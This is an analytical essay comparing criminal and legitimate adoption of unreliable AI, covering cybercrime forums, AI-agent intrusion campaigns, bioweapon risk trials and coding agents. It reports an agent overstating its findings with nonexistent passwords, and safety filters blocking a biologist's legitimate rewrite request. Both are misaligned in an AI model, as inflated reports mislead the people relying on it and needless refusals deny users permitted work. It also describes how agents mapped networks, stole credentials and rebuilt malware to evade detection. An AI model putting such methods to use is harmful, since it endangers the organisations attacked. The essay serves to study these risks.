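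Some crimes also need consistent results. Ciancaglini and Sancho consider a criminal who orders 100 hijacked computers to ask a chatbot for attack code. Some would receive code that doesn't run, and others would behave differently from the rest. This might barely weaken an attack that only floods a website with traffic. But ransomware victims pay because they believe they will get their files back, so a gang whose program sometimes destroyed files would lose future payments. The AI company could also stop every copy of the program at once by canceling the access key.

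The three laws are less useful for predicting when adoption will speed up. They allow for both slow adoption and a sudden surge, without a date for either, which makes them hard to prove wrong. In spring 2024, TrendAI expected that truly disruptive AI attacks would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months. Hughes and colleagues still found no major disruption 20 months later, within the forecast but near its end. By December 2025, the company was warning of attacks by networks of AI agents, as Mitchell (2025) reported from its new research in *Agentic AI set to turbocharge cybercrime automation*. Hilt and McArdle expect a "nexus event", a sudden surge in adoption, and say that falling returns from ransomware have prepared criminals for it. Yet according to Team Cymru's summary of McArdle's view in *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes*, ransomware pays too well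 for criminals to try anything else.

Trend also sells protection against the attacks it describes, and Hilt and McArdle's article ends by recommending two of the company's products. Trend profits from alarm, which makes its warnings less credible. TrendAI's more modest findings are more credible for the same reason, since the company had little to gain by reporting that criminals were adopting AI more slowly than legitimate industry.

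### How much to trust each source

Claims about cybercrime are often exaggerated. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observed that almost every cybercrime is called sophisticated, however ordinary it was, because the people who report it have reasons to make it sound impressive. A company that has lost its customers' data, for example, looks less careless if the thieves were highly skilled. Dupont and colleagues cite as an example of exaggeration a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim.

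Sceptical researchers also have prior views. Collier co-wrote both the 2022 paper and the larger forum study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which dismisses scenarios of AI escaping human control as effectively science fiction. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the study passed peer review, but much of its analysis depends on how two people interpreted the posts they read.

Forums also give an incomplete view. Hughes and colleagues covered only forums that anyone can join, so they missed private groups and state hackers. Dupont and colleagues covered more exclusive ones, but members may keep their most valuable methods to themselves, and some of the posts probably come from undercover analysts. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI tools worked well, someone would be selling them or writing guides. This argument is reasonable for specialised tools but weaker where an ordinary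 subscription is enough, and they saw users ask for AI-driven bots and be told to use a mainstream company's agent. They also treat silence as a sign of success for AI-written articles but of failure for hacking. The two cases differ in that article writers had first exchanged a lot of advice, whereas hackers never did.

AI companies can see the actual requests, which neither group of researchers can. Anthropic, for example, has reported that state-linked spies used its models in intrusions. But each company sees only its own users, and it can no longer see the requests of a hacker who switches to a model on his own computer. Such reports are therefore good evidence that a use exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

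### What survives of the claim

The forum evidence supports the view that misuse starts early where attempts take little effort and can be made in large numbers. Search spammers and bot operators took up AI while it still needed constant correction, and the high share of AI text in spam by April 2025 fits this. The evidence does not support the same view of skilled criminals. A 2023 estimate cited by TrendAI put the share of software developers using language models at up to 92%, while hackers were still debating whether the models were useful for crime. In programming, misuse therefore probably lagged behind legitimate use through 2025.

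Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that criminals are using AI more widely for the same jobs. In *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), Rapid7, another security vendor, reported in June that criminals use AI to write phishing messages, correct code, forge documents and sort stolen data, but contrary to expectations have not embraced fully autonomous hacking. It still describes the market for criminal AI as volatile and full of short-lived products. Rapid7 rates AI's help to beginners more highly than the academics do, but gives no count of users that could settle the disagreement.

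TRM Labs, which analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, has built an index of how deeply criminals have adopted AI. The company regards payments on public ledgers as a reasonable guide to crime more broadly. But a payment doesn't show whether a person or an AI model persuaded the victim, so the index depends on how analysts classify each case and can't be compared directly with a count of forum threads.

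The forum findings may no longer have held in the second half of 2026, because the data behind them end in July and December 2025. The complaints about bad code are the most likely to be out of date, since models have improved a great deal. Fear of exposure, shortage of money and the supply of free scripts depend less on the quality of the models and should change more slowly. Repeating the same searches on the same forums would show which of these had been holding skilled criminals back. Unreliability was the main obstacle if better models alone brought them to AI, but not if they still preferred their old scripts.

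## Network intrusions carried out by AI agents

In September 2025, a group of spies was using AI agents to carry out most of an intrusion campaign, while members of criminal forums were still complaining about AI-written code.

### The campaign of September 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into the networks of about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. After noticing the operation, Anthropic spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

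The group's software divided each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's computers, searched them for flaws, and wrote and tested programs to exploit what it found. Once inside, it collected passwords and keys, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The spies themselves decided when to break in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what to take.

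Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based partly on the number and speed of requests, so it measures activity more than importance. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

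### What the errors cost the spies

Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The spies therefore had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Much of the checking probably took little effort. A successful attack program made the victim's computer send back a signal, and a password could be tested by trying to log in. Recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes more knowledge. Going by the two examples, a person needed 7 to 30 minutes to review one target at both stages, so thirty targets would have taken fifteen hours at most. This excludes the time the spies spent building the software and following false leads, which Anthropic does not report.

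Errors can also attract attention, since every invented password an agent tries may leave a failed login in the victim's records. Anthropic doesn't mention any intrusion that failed because of this. It detected the campaign from sustained activity on its own service, the kind of exposure some forum members had feared.

The spies relied mainly on free, public hacking tools, so they had little else to expose. In the earlier example, an intruder who stood to gain $1 million and lose $50,000 needed a success rate of about 5% to break even. If a failure cost him only $1,000 in replacement servers and accounts, he would need about 0.1%.

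### Agents in the hands of criminals and lone hackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals and political activists were using agents in much the same way as the spies had.

| Who ran the operation | Organizations targeted | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-sponsored spies (September 2025) | About 30 | Broke into a handful |
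| Russian-linked spies | More than 20 | Took mail from at least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 | Took data from, or entered, at least 3 |
| French-speaking activist (spring 2026) | 42 | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Never reached the unreleased Claude model he wanted |

These results can't be compared as success rates, because a small political party is easier to break into than a large technology company. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it found, which probably makes agents look more successful than they usually are. The last row shows the difficulty of obtaining one specific target. The criminal stole valuable keys from one AI vendor but failed in more than a dozen attempts to reach the unreleased model.

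The operations also differed in how much they left to the agents. The Russian-linked spies made each targeting decision themselves. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, often gave agents a general goal and let them work out the rest. In one operation, agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. But a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so harm did not always increase with autonomy.

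Several of these hackers also avoided paying for AI. The activist ran his campaign for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers. When someone else pays for the model, the cost per attempt in the break-even formula falls almost to zero.

One person used two commercial AI tools to breach nine Mexican government agencies. The tools executed 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, according to research by the security company Check Point, reported by IT Brief New Zealand. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

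### ARTEX, and agents without supervision

Some criminals no longer supervise their agents much. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) examines an AI platform for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) that criminals had adopted. Check Point could see inside some of their control panels. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign, the agents produced over 400,000 messages about 292 targets without any instructions after the initial setup. The agents still made mistakes, and ordinary security precautions still worked.

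The agents' successes seem to have been rare and to have taken a lot of computing. The agents stole passwords and signing certificates, which can make a malicious program look like a trusted company's software, according to *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The headline of a Russian security news article, *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата* (Antipov, 2026), puts the yield at three useful certificates for 36 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or 12 billion tokens per certificate. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, each certificate would cost $1,200, which a criminal might pay if it helped him infect thousands of computers.

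Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live. The code later disappeared from GitHub, which had distributed it, but copies remained in use. Researchers have since identified 8,427 exposed control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The number of criminals may be lower, because the researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved may count more than once, and some panels may belong to lawful testers.

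### Why attackers may tolerate more errors

Well before ARTEX, security researchers had argued that unreliable AI would help attackers first. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from April 2025, that defenders have to keep their systems running, so they can't restart them constantly or install a repair that might break something. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted many other businesses. Attackers don't have to keep their victims' systems running.

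*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter, Song et al.) adds that a defender's false alarms interrupt legitimate work and its missed attacks may let an intruder in. If an agent wrongly blocks 1% of the 10,000 harmless events on a company's network each day, it causes 100 interruptions daily. Defenders are also slow to install patches, because someone has to test each one with all the software that depends on it. Hospitals take 471 days on average. Attackers care more about scale, and a method that fails on one system may work on the next.

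Bulut (2026) argues in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* that variation in a model's answers helps attackers, who can keep the best one, as the makers of sexual deepfakes did. A security team that gets inconsistent answers stops trusting the tool, even when it is right. Bulut also thinks people forgive human mistakes more readily than those made by AI. Security teams tend to stop using an agent that disconnects the wrong computer, whereas an analyst who does the same has to explain what happened. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that attackers who don't mind collateral damage gain most from this difference.

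Bulut cites the espionage campaign as evidence, and the spies did tolerate errors that would have filled a security team's records with false reports. But they also reviewed the agents' results before important steps, as a careful company would. Their position was easier because the review took minutes and a wrong result harmed nobody they cared about.

Neither Bulut nor Guo and colleagues expect the attackers' advantage to last. Guo and colleagues think defenders may eventually gain more, as AI finds and repairs flaws before software goes on sale. Bulut expects the change because defenders control their own networks, so they can test an agent's response on a few machines, limit what it can affect and undo it if it goes wrong.

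### Where attackers need reliability too

Lohn qualifies his own argument. An intruder usually has to pass several defenses in a row, and a mistake at any of them may end the attempt. How much this matters depends on whether the victim notices. Suppose an intrusion has n steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability s, and the victim notices a failed attempt with probability q and then throws the intruder out. If the agent can otherwise keep trying, it completes the intrusion with probability

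[s / (s + (1 − s)q)]ⁿ

For an intrusion of ten steps, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Victim notices 5% of failures | Victim notices 30% | Victim notices all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 72% | 35% |

An agent that fails half the time is therefore a serious danger to an organization that rarely checks its records, but not to one that checks them well. The formula tends to overstate the attacker's chances, since it assumes that an agent may succeed at a step after failing at it. But some intrusions need only one step. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let outsiders read private data from many web servers.

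How hackers use AI fits this reasoning. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Users of 69% of the accounts had AI help them develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, where a mistake may alert someone. A program that fails on the hacker's own computer doesn't carry that risk.

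That caution seems to be fading. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second, when more users also wanted help with live intrusions. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the shares may not hold for all hackers who use Claude.

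Failure can also expose an attacker's methods. When one defender detects a malicious program, others soon learn to recognise it, and Lohn expects that more attacks will give defenders more chances to trace them to their source. The Russian-linked spies reduced part of this risk by having their agents check whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went undetected. AI thus lowered the risk from a failed attempt as well as the resources needed to make one. Anthropic still identified the spies and linked them to a known Russian hacking group.

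Governments also have reason to be cautious because a cyberattack that damages a power grid may bring sanctions or even bombing in return, and an AI agent may misjudge what another country will tolerate. Lohn suggests that governments may want agents to be more reliable than human experts before letting them make such decisions, because they don't delegate many of these decisions even to reliable people. The approvals in the 2025 campaign are consistent with this, although the spies may only have wanted to catch false results. Fear of retaliation should deter sabotage more than spying, which governments largely accept from one another. It doesn't deter every attacker, as the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks showed in 2017 when they spread around the world with little regard for whom they hit.

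### Bug-finding, where defenders can check

Defenders adopted unreliable AI early to find software flaws because they could test each reported flaw before anyone acted on it. For example, a researcher can check a reported crash by running the program with the input that is supposed to cause it. A wrong report wastes a little computing time and perhaps some of an expert's attention.

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and computers. The model analyzed the code, and conventional testing tools and human reviewers confirmed the flaw. That year, an AI system built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, also found and repaired a real flaw in SQLite.

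By the summer of 2025, AI systems were regularly finding software flaws. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, lists the main events. In June, the company XBOW topped the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, after its AI submitted over 1,000 reports in a few months. In August, the seven finalists in DARPA's contest found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. The organizers had planted these flaws in real software, so they knew which reports were correct. The same month, Google announced that Big Sleep had found dozens of flaws in open-source projects.

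Song (2025) reported in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that models could discover previously unknown flaws for a few dollars. At that price, a software company can afford many wrong reports for each real flaw if it tests them automatically. Otherwise, the people who maintain the software have to weed out the wrong reports themselves.

### Whether attackers led

Defenders were probably the first to use AI to find flaws, which is a separate task from using those flaws against someone. The clearest public evidence of attackers using AI to discover unknown flaws comes from cases that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 on. The Changsha group's agents searched network equipment for flaws around the clock, tested their attacks on copies of the equipment in the group's laboratory, and produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented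 flaw to get into at least four websites.

If regular lawful use began in June 2025 and regular misuse began between December 2025 and August 2026, defenders started about 6 to 14 months before attackers. Intelligence agencies may have started earlier in secret, but the ease of checking is no reason to expect attackers to be first, because both sides can test a suspected flaw on their own computers, where a failure harms no one.

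The first intrusions run by AI agents are harder to date. Schneier and his coauthors say that a criminal had automated an entire attack with Claude by August 2025, but Anthropic later said that people were still closely directing that operation. The September campaign is therefore a better marker for the start of intrusions carried out mostly by agents. XBOW's agents had been probing companies' live systems with permission since at least June, so lawful users were a few months ahead in attacks on a single website.

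Attackers are probably ahead of lawful testers in using AI agents for longer intrusions that continue through a victim's internal network. They have run these regularly since late 2025, but there is no comparable public record of testers widely letting agents run unsupervised in clients' networks. Unlike a criminal, a tester who crashes a client's payment system may have to pay for the damage. If lawful use is still limited in December 2026, attackers are already about 15 months ahead. The lead could be much shorter, because testing firms don't publish how closely they supervise their agents, and criminals took ARTEX and similar tools from the testing profession.

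The difference is clearest in automated response, where an AI system decides what to do about an attack and does it. Antivirus programs have removed suspicious files automatically for decades, but only by following narrow rules. By 2025, AI tools could investigate security alerts and respond to some of them, yet Guo and colleagues found no work on using AI to install repairs across an organization. The Russian-linked spies had agents responding automatically to defenders by August 2026 at the latest, when the agents rebuilt malware that security products had recognised. Attackers therefore lead by at least four months in acting without approval. This lead may last longer than their lead in running intrusions, because a badly chosen repair can stop a hospital's computers, a more serious failure than malware that doesn't work.

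## Biological weapons, where failed attempts are costly

An AI agent can try thousands of stolen passwords in a night, and most of the wrong ones have no consequences for the intruder. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, meaning a germ or toxin intended to injure or kill people, gets far fewer attempts, and each failure may have serious consequences for them.

### What a failed attempt costs

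A single attempt can take weeks and use up materials the maker can't easily replace without attracting attention. An accident may infect the maker, and an unexplained illness or an odd purchase may alert the police. All of this raises the failure cost in the break-even formula, so the maker needs a higher success rate.

Mistakes are also hard to notice. A person working with microbes may not find out for weeks that an early step went wrong, and may never find out why. Suppose a process has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If mistakes show only at the end, one run in 64 succeeds, so the maker needs 384 steps on average. If the maker notices each mistake at once and repeats the step, the average is 12. An expert who spots mistakes early can therefore work with unreliable advice that would be useless to a beginner.

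Lawful biologists do the same kind of slow work as weapon makers, but they can order supplies openly, ask colleagues what went wrong, and fail without risking arrest. Many of them can therefore use a less reliable AI system than a weapon maker could. In fraud, criminals can usually use a less reliable system than lawful users can.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons program of any known group outside a government. In the early 1990s, members with scientific training released what they believed was deadly anthrax in Tokyo, hoping to hasten the doomsday their leader had predicted. Nobody is known to have died. The cult's sprayers kept clogging and its anthrax strain was harmless, according to the security news site OODA Loop. The cult then turned to chemical weapons. Its attack on the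 Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995 eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, Zanders writes in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Because Aum's strain was harmless, another hundred attempts would also have failed, so a calculation that treated the attempts as independent would have overstated the cult's chances. The failures did the cult less harm than one might expect. Neighbors complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, but the authorities did not discover the cause until years later. Aum's biological program failed because the cult lacked expertise, not because the police intervened.

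NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that Aum is a key data point for judging the risk of bioterrorism because so few groups have tried it. A later study, led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, drew on long interviews with leading Aum members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The study concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

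Bleek counts only one comparable attempt by anyone other than a government, the mailing of anthrax to American news organizations and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. Some scientists doubt the FBI's evidence, but if the FBI is right, a specialist carried out the attempt that killed people.

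### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and by working beside others. A trained biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy without being able to explain how they can tell. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programs, argues that lack of knowledge is a greater obstacle to biological weapons than lack of materials.

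Even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not translate easily into weapons, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her views. Much depends on scientists sharing their practices and learning from one another, and a secret group can do little of either. She does not expect AI to remove this obstacle, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. People have predicted since the 1980s that one technique or another would let amateurs make such weapons, and the record so far supports her view. But that record includes very few attempts, and none by people who could consult a capable AI model.

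### A trial with 153 novices

The largest test of whether AI can make up for this missing experience took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts.

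Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

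The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks.

| Share finishing the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task, though they came close on growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

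AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group but were about as likely to ask for the right ones, because the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and ingredients. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the press article *Bio hazards* that the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the same article that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

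### What the trial cannot show

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Participants in the trial also risked little by failing. They had free materials, a working laboratory and no reason to fear the police, and the researchers gave them separate, partly simplified tasks instead of one continuous project. Even so, more than nine in ten did not finish. A secret group would have to obtain its own equipment and supplies, so someone who succeeded in the trial might still be unable to make a weapon.

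But later models are much stronger, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their result also doesn't cover trained users, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. In a test that Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 for plans written with a model's help and 0.37 for plans written with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Written tests also overstate novices' abilities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in 2026 that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems solved at a computer, a far larger gain than anyone has measured in laboratory work.

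By early December 2026, nobody seemed to have published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models, or any laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists. Expert forecasts provide some evidence instead. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Such forecasts may be unreliable, because the experts and forecasters who predicted the trial's results expected AI to more than double the completion rate.

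### A group that accepts long odds

Aum is also the main evidence for the opposing view, since Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. A group that values a catastrophe very highly has a large B in the break-even formula, so even a very low success rate may seem worthwhile to it. A rare success could also kill a great many people. If ten groups each had a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 10,000.

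Such a group's low reliability requirement is different from a willingness to die or go to prison, though the two are easy to confuse. The earlier formula for network intrusions, with a single step, gives the chance that the group ever succeeds. Here q is the chance that a failure ends the project because the maker is dead, under arrest or out of money.

If one failure in ten ends the project, a group with a 2% success rate per attempt has a 17% chance of eventually succeeding. If half of failures end the project, the chance is 4%. Fanatics' willingness to die doesn't reduce the chance that a failure ends the project, because a dead maker can't try again, and it may increase that chance if it makes them careless. A government laboratory's staff may refuse to take any personal risk, yet the laboratory can keep trying despite a low success rate because it has protective equipment, a budget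 and no police to fear.

AI could help such groups most by telling them why an attempt failed. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate danger, because language models can help users troubleshoot and can substitute for experience that used to take decades to acquire. In the six-step example, advice that revealed each mistake immediately would reduce the work from 384 steps to 12 without making any single step more likely to succeed. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity expert, goes further in the interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, arguing that AI is already dissolving the tacit-knowledge barrier. The trial doesn't support his claim for novices using 2025 models, because the models' troubleshooting was unreliable. It is still unknown whether he is right about better models or better-trained users.

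GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the overall risk by combining capability tests with historical cases and expert judgment. This is sensible because test scores alone do not show how many people would try or how soon they would give up. But there have been so few past attempts that the estimates depend heavily on expert judgment.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

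Anthropic assesses its models against two levels of danger in chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the model's tests and risks. It places the model above the first threshold and below the second, CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, which had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

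For the November judgment, expert teams worked on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic described these failures of judgment as subtle but pervasive.

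Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has not stated what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a step change. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures.

The results partly support his doubt. The estimate of labor saved rose by almost 80% in the seven weeks between the two models while feasibility stayed low, so how close the threshold seems depends largely on which measure is used. If poor judgment keeps a model below CB-2, a user who could filter out the bad ideas might get much more from the same model. However, Anthropic's teams included experts who presumably did some of this filtering, and their reports still scored low on feasibility.

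### Five research projects that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse included five biology cases. All involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). Their projects concerned the chikungunya virus, bird flu, relatives of the smallpox virus, and toxins. One case was a grant application by a group tied to a military research institute. After Claude refused to help, the group turned to another company's model.

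The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, and blocked it because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, told Gounder that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Some of the scientists had hidden their location to get access, which might point to a secret program or might only mean that they wanted the best tools for their careers.

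If some of these scientists were misusers, they were skilled enough to judge a model's answers, and the laboratory trial did not include such users. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models (ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026)).

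### When lawful biologists took up AI

Biologists were getting useful results from AI in legitimate research by September 2025, when scientists reported using a specialised model to design the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. About 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. That was enough because the scientists could build the designs in a laboratory and discard the failures safely. No public case shows anyone making a biological weapon with AI's help, so legitimate use is ahead of misuse in biology.

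General-purpose models followed a similar course. Rob Patro, who develops software for genetic research, had rewritten several of his laboratory's programs with Anthropic's Opus models by mid-2026. He could check the results because programs are easy to test. But in *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recounts that when he asked the newly released Claude Fable 5 to plan another rewrite that June, its safety filter rejected the request and offered him the weaker Opus 4.8.

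Safeguards against misuse of the strongest models have delayed some lawful biologists who would have accepted the models' mistakes. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August it cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By November, biomedical organizations could apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Turner, in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* (2026), found Fable 5.2 impressive but warned that anyone doing real biology with it would probably still run into its safeguards.

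## Legitimate users who accept unreliable AI, and those who cannot

Patro could let AI rewrite his laboratory's programs because tests would show him whether the new versions worked. Most programmers can also test the code AI writes, and they began using AI when it still failed more often than it succeeded.

### Programmers

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, released a trial version of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It ran on OpenAI's Codex model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. Copilot's users accepted only about 30% of its suggestions, according to *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), but they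 could reject a bad one with little more than a glance.

Many programmers adopted AI before they trusted it. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the tools' accuracy and 46% distrusted it.

In 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for an agent that can edit files and run programs on its own. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that people in technical jobs took up the agent earlier than others. They describe software as a field where AI output is comparatively easy to verify. Other users are now catching up. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex on personal accounts grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though from a tiny starting number.

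### Agents that fail half the time

OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents that fail more than half the time at many kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Agents also succeeded more often at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

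An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can be well worth using if a researcher can recognize its failures. Suppose a finished task saves $600 of a researcher's time, checking each result takes $100 of the researcher's time, and computing costs $50 per attempt. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 25%. At 23% it would lose $12 per task on average, and at 46% it would gain $126.

This calculation treats every failure as worthless, but a person can often rescue a failed attempt. An earlier OpenAI report in the same series, from September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who notices an agent going wrong can correct it and keep the rest of its work, whereas a bank that sends a payment to the wrong account has no comparable work to keep.

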